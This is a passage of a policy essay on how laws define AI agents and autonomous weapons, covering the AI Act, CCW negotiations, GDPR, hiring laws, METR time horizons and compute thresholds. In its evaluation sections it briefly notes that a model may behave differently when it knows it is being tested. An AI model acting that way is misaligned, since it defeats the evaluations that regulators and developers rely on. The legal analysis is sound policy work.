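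Under the AI Act, OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose model and has the corresponding duties. The shop is the provider of the AI system, because the Act defines that provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The shop is also the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system in its work. The European Commission supports this reading, explaining that an agent usually counts as a system because it has an interface as well as a model.

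The payment company probably has no duties under the Act. Article 25 requires suppliers of tools to agree in writing to give a system's provider the information it needs, but only if the system is high-risk, which a refund agent is unlikely to be. The article also exempts most free and open-source tools.

The shop therefore has the duties for the whole agent, although it knows the least about the model. This is easier to defend because the shop chose the tools and permissions and alone decided that the agent could send money without asking. But the shop can't find out by itself why the model sometimes refunds the wrong customer, and the Act doesn't oblige the payment company to help outside the high-risk category.

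American state AI laws mostly define two roles, developer and deployer. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* notes that Colorado's 2024 AI law defined deploying as "to use a high-risk artificial intelligence system". Colorado repealed and replaced that law in May 2026, according to Forkast. Other proposals have added integrators and distributors. The shop fits the integrator role well, since an integrator is roughly a company that builds someone else's model into its own product.

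The California law that SB 1106 would have amended shows how a two-role scheme can miss someone. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces or "substantially modifies" an AI system for members of the public to use. The model company and the author of the scaffold could both be developers. A firm that connects a payroll tool to an agent for its own staff is probably not one, because the public doesn't use the result, even though the tool may be the most dangerous part of the system.

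The law firm Steptoe notes in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* that liability rules usually assume clearly defined roles, and that agents don't fit this assumption well. Better names for the roles would help a little, but attaching each duty to whoever controls the relevant part of the system would probably help more. The model company would test the model, the scaffold's supplier would make sure that actions can be logged and stopped, and whoever connects a tool or loosens a permission would be responsible for that choice. In the shop's case, the duties would fall on two companies and the shop itself, and the law would not have to decide which of them made "the agent".

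### Whether agents need their own definition

The European Commission considers that AI agents don't need a separate definition in the AI Act, at least for now. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the legislature chose functional, technology-neutral wording so that it wouldn't have to keep updating the definition. The paper distinguishes agents by their ability to call tools autonomously, plan over several steps, interact with their environment and adapt as they go. These properties increase risks that the Act already addresses in principle, though applying it to them takes separate analysis.

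Rules that apply whether or not software counts as an agent have clear advantages. An agent that unfairly rejects a job applicant does the same harm as a simpler program would, and the employer can't escape such rules by disputing whether its software is an agent. Every new category also creates a new boundary to argue about, as California found with a bill that nobody opposed.

The argument fails when a legislature wants to impose a duty that makes sense only for agents. Requiring every AI system to log its actions and have a spending limit, for example, would make no sense for a spam filter. The AI Act already allows a model's autonomy and tool use to count towards systemic risk. The European Commission calls its position "only preliminary", and its enforcement arm, the AI Office, is paying for outside help to evaluate the safety of agents.

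A legislature therefore doesn't need to define agents until it has a duty to attach to them, and it should then write the definition for that duty. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill in the US Senate, roughly follows this approach. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), the bill would require a consumer's agent with access to sensitive data and accounts, such as email and credit cards, to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would. The reason for that duty is the agent's access. Whether the agent broke its task into steps matters little to someone whose credit card it has misused. A company can also tell whether its product holds card details without legal advice.

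## Definitions that turn on who makes the decision

Decision-based definitions depend on whether a machine or a person makes a given decision, so they apply regardless of how the software works or what anyone calls it. Paragraph 25 contains such a test, alongside its list of functions, in the words "without intervention by a human being operating the system". European data protection law has had one since 1995. The weakness of these tests is that a system's owner can add a person to the process but give that person little power to change the outcome.

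### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense classifies weapons by who picks the target in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which expressly includes weapons that select and engage targets by themselves even when an operator supervises and can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch are an example.

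Under the clause about supervision, the Phalanx is still autonomous when a sailor watches it with a hand on the off switch, because the sailor has not chosen its targets. A law on AI agents could copy the clause almost word for word, so that a company could not argue that its agent was under human direction just because a programmer could have stopped it.

The classification matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development starts and again before troops receive them, while semi-autonomous weapons generally don't. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) includes a flow chart to help staff work out whether a weapon needs this review.

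The two definitions overlap. One depends on what a weapon "can" do and the other on what it is "intended" to do, and a homing missile may meet both. The United States told the GGE in 2025 that an operator generally fires such a missile expecting it to find the target the operator has in mind. If the area contains only one enemy ship, the operator has clearly chosen it. If the crew widens the search area until it contains five ships, the missile picks one of them, and Sari thinks it then starts to become an autonomous weapon. The classification therefore depends partly on how a crew fires the missile, but officials have to decide about the review years before it is fired.

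Other weapons are easier to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that classification depends on "target judgment", and gives the example of the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. The directive may change soon, if it hasn't already. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days.

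### Subparagraph A

Subparagraph A of Paragraph 25 makes a similar distinction for the CCW. A weapon meets the definition even if a person has set the potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target, or "specific group of targets", that it will engage.

The second sentence was a late addition. In the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), subparagraph A contained only an early version of the first sentence. According to Sari, the Chair added the exclusion on 5 March 2026, when it covered only people who chose "the specific target(s)". The reference to groups came in June.

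Groups of targets were a problem for the definition because soldiers usually define a group by its characteristics. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan told the session of 31 August that if such a group counted as specific, "the second sentence undoes the first". A commander could send a munition to hunt for tanks over a wide area, and the munition would fall outside the definition because the commander had chosen the group "tanks". The ICRC had the same worry and proposed "group of specific targets" instead. Russia objected that this wording would let a whole group count as one target, so that nobody had to acquire each member of it.

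Norway tried to settle the meaning with examples the next morning. According to another United Nations transcript, Norway understood the exclusion to cover either one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one collection of targets in the same place at the same time, such as a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, even if the operator had picked out each of them.

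On 4 September the Chair recorded an understanding that mostly agrees with Norway's. Under it, a specific group is one that the personnel themselves have determined. His example, according to a United Nations transcript, was "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The definition still covers a system that decides which members of a category to attack. This resolves Pakistan's case of the tanks, but not clearly Norway's case of the three soldiers. The personnel have determined those targets, which suggests that the definition excludes the weapon, but the soldiers are not a formation.

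### A choice that goes out of date

Brazil raised the different problem that a weapon may search for a chosen target for a long time. It accepted that the exclusion was meant to protect fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades and which fly only briefly. But a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) might search "for hours or even days", and by then the conditions under which somebody chose the target may no longer hold. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole for the same reason, telling the afternoon session that the operator's assessment "degrades over time", according to a United Nations transcript.

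Suppose a commander picks out a particular rocket launcher in an empty field at dawn and sends a drone to attack it. That afternoon, the drone finds the launcher parked beside a school. A person chose the target, but nobody decided to attack it beside a school.

Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". This condition would broaden the definition because it would exclude fewer weapons. Germany, Switzerland, Panama and Ireland were among those who liked the idea, and the Chair put a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", into his next draft.

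Israel replied that the definition should depend on who determines the target, rather than on when the weapon carries out that choice. China pointed out that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know beforehand exactly when one will go off. Requiring people to determine the moment would therefore classify many old weapons as autonomous. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore doubted that anyone could "determine" circumstances, because the weather and the enemy change, and proposed instead that personnel should "take into account the anticipated circumstances".

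Brazil and Ireland were right about the problem, and Israel's answer works only for short flights. But China and Singapore were right about the wording. A commander can limit where and how long a drone searches, but can't determine what will be standing next to the target. It would have been easier to apply a time limit, with a choice of target expiring after, say, an hour, although delegates would have had to agree on the number. The understanding that the Chair read out on 4 September covered what a group is, but not how long a choice of target remains valid.

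### Software that recommends targets

Decision-support systems such as Israel's Habsora recommend targets, but a person decides whether to attack. In an essay written before the GGE finished its work, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that the draft characterization would not cover such systems. The adopted text doesn't cover them either, because it includes only weapons that engage targets without human intervention. France said on 31 August that if a human does the targeting, humanitarian law applies but Paragraph 25 does not.

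Sari accepts the distinction, but notes that such software may sometimes leave the operator only to confirm what it recommends. An officer who has twenty seconds to decide on a recommendation has intervened, but may have contributed almost nothing to the decision.

CSIS would treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it would also cover a lot of software that only sorts intelligence. SIPRI warned that adding decision-support systems to the talks could send the group "back to square one" on the definition. Negotiators in Geneva probably had to leave these systems out to reach agreement, but this means an army can avoid any future rules on LAWS by having a soldier press a button at the end.

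### Credit scores and the word "solely"

The EU's highest court has dealt with the same gap in civilian life. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and contest the outcome.

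Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A literal reading would let a company avoid the article by having an employee sign every decision. European privacy regulators said in guidelines first adopted in 2017 that a company can't avoid it by "fabricating human involvement", and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in cutting off several drivers for suspected fraud.

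The SCHUFA case, which the Court of Justice decided in December 2023, was harder because it involved two companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, and argued that it made no decisions because the lender did.

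The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no protection, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender, to which it might apply, didn't know how the score worked.

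The ruling keeps the word "solely" but applies it to an earlier stage. A computer alone produced the score, so it doesn't matter that a bank employee read it afterwards. The same reasoning would treat a Habsora recommendation as the selection of a target if officers approved nearly all such recommendations. The approval rate would be hard to prove because armies don't publish how often officers reject a recommended target, whereas a court can order a bank to show how often it departs from the scores. "Draws strongly" is also vague, and a lender that used the score as one factor among several could reasonably argue that it didn't draw strongly on it.

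### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making.

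The city's rules then narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some probably used no such software and others may have concluded that their recruiters had enough discretion to put the tool outside the definition. Nobody outside the company can check, so Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

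In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years.

Weak enforcement thus explains some of the missing audits, and a better definition would not have fixed that. But the definition made enforcement harder. A rejected candidate can't complain about how much weight a recruiter gave a score without knowing the score existed, and an inspector can't tell from a website how much it counted. The law would have been easier to enforce if it had covered every tool that scores candidates, however recruiters used the scores.

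### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. These include decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. The rules entitle people to a notice and an explanation, and in many cases let them opt out.

The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which they define as using its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This is the best definition of human intervention in any of these laws, because an employee who approves a list without reading it clearly doesn't count as involved. However, the test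 also makes the rules' scope narrow. An earlier draft included technology that was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped this in 2025 after businesses objected.

California's civil rights regulators went further in separate rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025. These rules cover a system that makes an employment decision or merely "facilitates" one made by a person. They mostly confirm that existing discrimination law applies to such systems, and they require employers to keep records for four years.

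Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. It defined a substantial factor as one that was generated by an AI system, assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

The differences are clearest when the laws are applied to one employer, whose software gives each job applicant a score.

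| What the recruiter does | GDPR, "solely" | New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | California privacy rules, "substantially replace" | Colorado's 2024 law, "substantial factor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the software rejects low scores | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Approves the rejections in bulk, unread | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Studies each application but gives the score most weight | Possibly covered, after SCHUFA | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
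| Studies each application and gives the score least weight | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the score could change the outcome |

As California defines it, "substantially replace" is close to the European test of "solely", though it sounds broader. After SCHUFA, the European test may even be the wider of the two. Colorado's wording was the hardest to avoid, because the law still applied if an employer added a careful recruiter. It was also the most expensive for employers, who would have had duties for software that rarely affected anyone's chances.

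An employer can move down the table without changing its software, by telling recruiters to do more or by claiming that it has. If the recruiters do more, the law has helped applicants get a proper human review. If they don't, the employer has escaped its duties as Tesla did by keeping a driver nominally in charge.

### One decision in a task of several hundred steps

All of these laws assume an identifiable decision, such as a refused loan or a rejected application. An AI agent working for an hour may run several hundred commands, and a law that depends on who decides has to specify which of those commands are decisions.

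Counting every command an agent runs as a decision would be unworkable. Most commands open a file or search for a word, and a person who had to consider each one would soon stop reading them. Counting only the original instruction would not work either, because a person always gives it, and no agent would ever count as making a decision.

Civilian law suggests a better way to count decisions, by outcomes that significantly affect somebody. Suppose an employer's agent takes 300 steps to read forty applications, look up the applicants' former employers, rank everyone and email thirty rejections. By this count it has made thirty decisions, one for each person rejected. But the ranking matters more than the emails. A manager who approves the emails but accepts the ranking unread has decided very little, and under the reasoning in SCHUFA the ranking would itself be the decision.

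Subparagraph A helps in judging what a person has approved. If an agent lists ten files by name and asks to delete them, a programmer who agrees has chosen a specific group. If the programmer approves "delete the temporary files", he or she has chosen only a category, and the agent decides which files are temporary. Claude Code lets a user give both kinds of approval, by allowing one command or by telling it not to ask again about similar ones. A law could treat the first kind as a human decision and the second as a delegation to the agent.

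Brazil's objection also applies here. A programmer may approve a list of files, and a colleague may save new work in one of them before the agent reaches it. Software can handle this more easily than a missile can, because the scaffold can quickly check whether a file has changed since the approval and, if it has, request approval again.

### How often people approve what agents do

Usage data suggest that many experienced users already rarely approve an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40%. In March 2026 the company reported that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts they received.

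A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without thinking, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful user would approve most requests too. But Anthropic gave the figure as a reason to build auto mode, arguing that people who see so many prompts stop paying close attention. It had already reported in October 2025 that confining the agent to a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal use.

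Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one human message and the next.) They seem to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may well be better supervision, but under Directive 3000.09 it would count as supervising an autonomous system, because the agent acts unless somebody stops it.

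Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of tool calls came from agents with some human involvement, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, often without access to the whole product, so "some human involvement" could range from checking every step to reading a report at the end.

These figures come from one company and predate the recent versions of Claude Code that start in auto mode, so the share of unattended work is probably higher now. They still show that if a law defined an AI agent by the absence of human approval, neither the agent's developer nor a regulator could say in advance which sessions the law would cover.

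### The case for regulating decisions

The main argument for decision-based rules is that they attach duties to the decisions that can harm people, whatever technology is used. The drafters of Article 22 of the GDPR had never seen an AI agent, but the article applies without amendment to one that rejects job applicants.

These rules also impose no duties on most users. A programmer whose agent fixes tests all night, for example, makes no significant decision about anyone. A legislature mainly worried about unfair treatment in hiring, lending or housing therefore has little reason to define agents.

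However, rules on decisions can't replace rules on what agents are able to do, because much of the harm agents can do doesn't involve a decision about a person. An agent that deletes a company's database, leaks its customers' records or breaks into another firm's computers may affect thousands of people. Article 22 would not apply in these cases, though other laws on security and liability might.

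Even when a law should regulate decisions, human involvement works better as a duty than as an exemption. A statute could cover every system that scores, ranks or decides about people in a listed field, and then require less of operators that can show real human review, judged by California's three conditions. Operators would have to record how often their reviewers disagreed with the software and how long the reviews took. An employer that thinks its recruiters have enough discretion would therefore have to produce evidence of their review, whereas the New York law lets it publish nothing.

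## Definitions that turn on what a system is capable of

Paragraph 25 defines a LAWS by what the system is able to do, whether or not anyone built it for that purpose or has used it that way. According to the United Nations transcript, the GGE's Chair told delegates on 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report, that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." He recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner in which the weapon engages its target. Proposals to use a system's design purpose or primary function as the test instead had failed.

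A capability test is harder to evade than the tests in the last two sections, because an owner can't escape it by adding a person or changing a setting. But an AI model can do many things, especially once someone connects it to tools, so a literal reading of "capable" could bring almost every model on the market under the law.

### The proposal to write "designed to"

The draft that delegates discussed on 31 August described a system that "can" identify, select and engage a target. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, India and Israel asked to replace "can" with "designed to". Israel argued that a weapon's design best reflects its intended use, which matters when governments define and review weapons. It added that the parties had already agreed to similar wording in other CCW protocols. India said its preference was not a red line. China wanted the text to describe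 systems that were both designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

One of those older protocols, Protocol III, restricts incendiary weapons, which it defines as those "primarily designed to" set fire to objects or burn people. Shells filled with white phosphorus can cause terrible burns, but armies buy them mainly to make smoke or light up a battlefield, so on most readings the protocol does not cover them. India acknowledged that the phrase had led to disputes, but argued that "designed to" without "primarily" was different. The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines gives that argument some support, because it dropped "primarily" from an earlier CCW definition so that a state could not keep a mine that kills people by giving it a second purpose.

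Even without "primarily", a manufacturer can influence the outcome by how it describes its product. Switzerland warned that the change would shift attention from what a system can actually do to its "stated design purpose". Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove", since engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect that soldiers can put to several uses. Ireland said the phrase would present another loophole, and Mexico feared it would exclude a whole range of weapons, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Chair was also reluctant, remarking that the wording came from another protocol.

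His revision that afternoon nearly brought the idea back. It dropped the word "can" and described components that "operate together to identify, select, and engage" a target. Britain asked to restore "can", and the next morning Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa supported the request, while Israel and Greece preferred "to", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. "To" can express a purpose, so a manufacturer could have argued that its components worked together to do something else. The adopted phrase, "is capable of", does not allow that argument.

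### Design, use and capability compared

A company might sell a drone for destroying radars, with software that could also recognise and attack lorries without an operator. Under a design test, the company's plans and documents determine whether the drone is an autonomous anti-vehicle weapon. Under a use test, it becomes one when an army first uses it against lorries. Under a capability test, it is one from the day it leaves the factory, even if no army ever uses it that way.

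Design tests work better in civilian law than in arms control, because a company's own statements can bind it. The AI Act bases most of its high-risk rules on a system's "intended purpose", which is determined from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that advertises an agent for screening job applicants can't later deny that it intended the agent for hiring. The Act also applies a use test to customers. If the company leaves hiring out of its documents and a customer uses the agent for hiring, Article 25 can make the customer the provider, with the provider's duties.

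That arrangement suits harms that come from using a system for a sensitive purpose. It does much less to address harm from an agent that deletes a database while fixing tests, since the developer intended the agent to fix tests and the customer used it for that.

A use test is accurate, but it often comes too late for an army or a regulator that wants to review a system before anyone relies on it. In August, the ICRC (2026) combined tests of design and use when it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Either would be enough for the ban to apply, so a maker could not protect an army by declaring some other purpose, and an army could not excuse a weapon built to hunt people by saying that it had only fired at vehicles. This seems a sensible way to write a prohibition, but a definition that decides which systems need testing has to apply before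 they are used, and capability is the better basis for it.

The main objection to capability tests is that they cover too much. China raised it about battlefield flares, and Czechia about missile defences. India pointed out that the components of a LAWS are mostly dual-use and have more peaceful applications than military ones, so a wide definition could hamper civilian research. Norway replied that including defensive guns like the Phalanx would do no harm, because they raise no particular concerns about human control and the operative rules could treat them accordingly. Like the committee in California, Norway also thought a definition would be easier to narrow later than to broaden. Norway is right as long as the later rules treat the harmless cases lightly.

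### Being able to do something and doing it well

South Africa proposed on 31 August that the definition require a LAWS to be able to "positively identify" its target, hoping to make the definition more certain and the weapons more reliable. Norway sympathised with the aim but objected that the definition would cover only weapons that identify targets well. Norway said there is "all the more reason to be concerned" about a weapon that can't.

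A law on AI agents could easily make the same mistake. If it covered only systems that complete complex tasks reliably, it would exempt an agent that often misread its instructions and deleted the wrong files. Schuett made this point about a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. A definition should therefore cover any system that can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, even if it does so badly. How well the system performs matters for judging how much harm it could do if somebody set it a harmful goal or left it unsupervised.

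### When every model is capable of being an agent

A basic scaffold is a short program that anyone can download for free. If "capable of" includes what a model could do with a scaffold, a definition of agents as systems "capable of pursuing a goal over several steps by taking actions" would cover nearly every current language model before anyone had built an agent with it.

The problem is milder for weapons. A drone that a pilot flies by remote control may need only new software to find and attack targets by itself, and the Chair's statement does not make clear whether that drone is already "capable" of doing so. But writing and testing that software normally takes a specialist team, whereas a customer can add a scaffold to a model in an afternoon.

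A legislature could narrow the test to what the product can do as supplied, including in modes that are off by default but that the user can switch on. Claude Code would then be an agent in every mode. The bare model that Anthropic rents to developers would not be an agent, and neither would a translation app built on it that could only translate. A company could avoid this rule by selling the model and the scaffold separately, perhaps through two subsidiaries. The law could prevent this by treating as one product any parts that one group of companies supplies or advertises for use with each other. The rule would still not apply to a model company whose customers all use someone else's scaffold, but then the company that assembled the agent would have the duties, as the French shop does under the AI Act.

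The law could also count what a product can be made to do with ordinary tools. American gun law takes a similar approach to unfinished weapons. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that "will or is designed to or may readily be converted to" fire a projectile by means of an explosive. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that applied this definition to some kits of parts. The court noted that a person who had never seen one of the kits had built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. An equivalent test for AI would count what a competent programmer could make a model do within, say, a day, using free software.

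Almost any recent model could act as an agent if given ordinary tools, so the ordinary-tools test does not separate agents from other AI. It is more useful for deciding how a developer should evaluate its model. Customers will certainly add scaffolds, and a developer that tested only the model's written answers would miss most of what customers could do with it.

The remaining option is to cover only systems above a set level of capability. For example, a law could apply stricter rules to agents that can finish a day's skilled work without help. Somebody would have to measure what agents can do to apply such a law.

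### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* divides the calculation into three steps. Researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete each task, from a few seconds to many hours. They then estimate how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. Finally, they find the horizon, which is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%.

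Suppose an agent attempts a large number of tasks of four different lengths, with these results.

| Time a skilled person needs | Share of tasks the agent completes |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. These figures are invented, and they assume that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. The chance of success is then *h* / (*h* + *t*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task. METR fits a similar S-shaped curve to real results, but estimates the curve's steepness from the data.

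The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not how long the agent can work unattended. The agent may finish or fail much sooner.

METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. If a legislature had set a threshold of eight hours in March 2025, well above every existing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed it within twelve months, on METR's central estimate.

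### What changes the result

Whether a system met the legal definition could depend on the success rate the law chose. METR estimated in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people twelve hours or more with a 50% success rate, but only tasks of about one hour with an 80% success rate. Under an eight-hour threshold, the model would qualify at the 50% rate but fall far below the threshold at the 80% rate.

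A business won't rely on an agent that fails half the time, so an 80% rate may seem more natural for a law. But a much lower rate may be enough for misuse, because someone who uses an agent to break into computers can let it fail repeatedly, as long as it gets in once. If the agent in the table had four attempts at each 16-hour task, and a program could check which attempt had worked, its success rate on those tasks would rise from 20% to 59%. Its 50% horizon would rise from four hours to about 21, with no change to the model. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice an agent often fails twice for the same reason, so extra attempts would raise the score by less.

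The scaffold can matter as much as the budget, as it did for GPT-3.5 in the early result Liu cites. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold could submit its model with a poor scaffold and let customers find a better one. To prevent this, a regulator would need to specify a scaffold and a budget, or require the developer to make a serious effort to get the best possible result.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR uses mostly software tasks, but people who share its chart often treat it as evidence about office work in general, a habit that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises. An agent with a 27-hour horizon in programming may be much worse at negotiating a contract, so a law on purchasing agents would need a different set of tasks. Tasks also become too easy as models improve. In its report for February 2026, METR (2026) explained that most of its original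 tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones.

Long tasks are also expensive to create and time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking its figure of about twelve hours for Opus 4.6 literally. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those its researchers had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a regulator could not have shown with any confidence that the model was above an eight-hour threshold, nor could Anthropic have shown that it was below. METR's newer tasks may have reduced this uncertainty, but suitable tasks are always scarcest for the most capable models, which a safety law would most need to cover.

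A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. INHR, an organisation that runs expert discussions on military AI, raised this possibility with the GGE on 31 August. It recommended testing agentic systems as complete systems under realistic and varied conditions. That is good advice, but varied conditions make a test harder to standardise, and companies would expect a standard test if the result decided whether they needed a licence.

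Time horizons are therefore useful evidence for a regulator that can weigh them along with other results, but they make a poor legal threshold. They are even less useful to a small firm that has connected a new tool to its agent and wants to know whether the agent now meets that threshold.

### Counting operations instead

Legislatures have mostly used the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy for its capability, instead of measuring capability directly. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with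 more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, its developer must publish a report on it, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. Language models read text in short pieces called tokens. For each token in the training text, a standard model needs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to learn from the result. The total is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An engineer can check this estimate against the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running them for 100 days at 40% of that speed gives about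 3.5 × 10^25 operations. This model would be over the European threshold and under the Californian one.

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that training compute is easier to predict and measure than capability. A company knows the approximate figure months before release, in time to prepare for its duties, whereas a capability test can only be run on a model that already exists. The figure comes from simple arithmetic, so lawyers have little to dispute. It doesn't depend on the scaffold, budget or tasks chosen for a test, and poor performance by the model doesn't lower it. A high threshold also exempts small firms without a special clause, because they can't afford that much computation.

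The threshold can be useful without matching capability exactly. In the AI Act, it only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the threshold is part of the definition, so even a very capable model is not a frontier model if it falls below the threshold.

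### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer gave evidence against California's threshold of 10^26 training operations in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, and that some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which get more out of each operation.

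SB 53's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes some models that were at the frontier when they came out. Anthropic is still covered by the law, because "most" implies that at least one of its models was above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a report on a new model applies only to models above the threshold. A company that copied Anthropic's efficiency but never trained a model above the threshold could reach the same capabilities and have no duties under this law.

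From the start, the old British definition of an autonomous weapon required capabilities far beyond those of any existing weapon. A compute threshold can start out roughly right but become too high as algorithms improve. Kaplan's figures are evidence that this has already happened to the 10^26 threshold. They do not show the same for 10^25, because a model can be below 10^26 and still well above 10^25.

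Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. This weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute, because outsiders evidently don't know the figure, and a regulator who suspected a company of understating it would need access to the company's records. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate its models, so independent confirmation of its figures would be better. Still, a company gains little by announcing that its best models fall outside a safety law, and nobody else has published better data.

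Even an honest count of compute requires decisions about what to include. If a developer uses a large existing model to write the training text for a smaller one, the law has to specify whether the larger model's work counts towards the smaller one's total. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a related problem in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, when they tried to define which uses of computing power a company should limit to slow AI progress. They wanted a definition that companies couldn't avoid by relabelling their activities and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They chose to include too much rather than too little, which for a compute threshold would mean counting the larger model's work.

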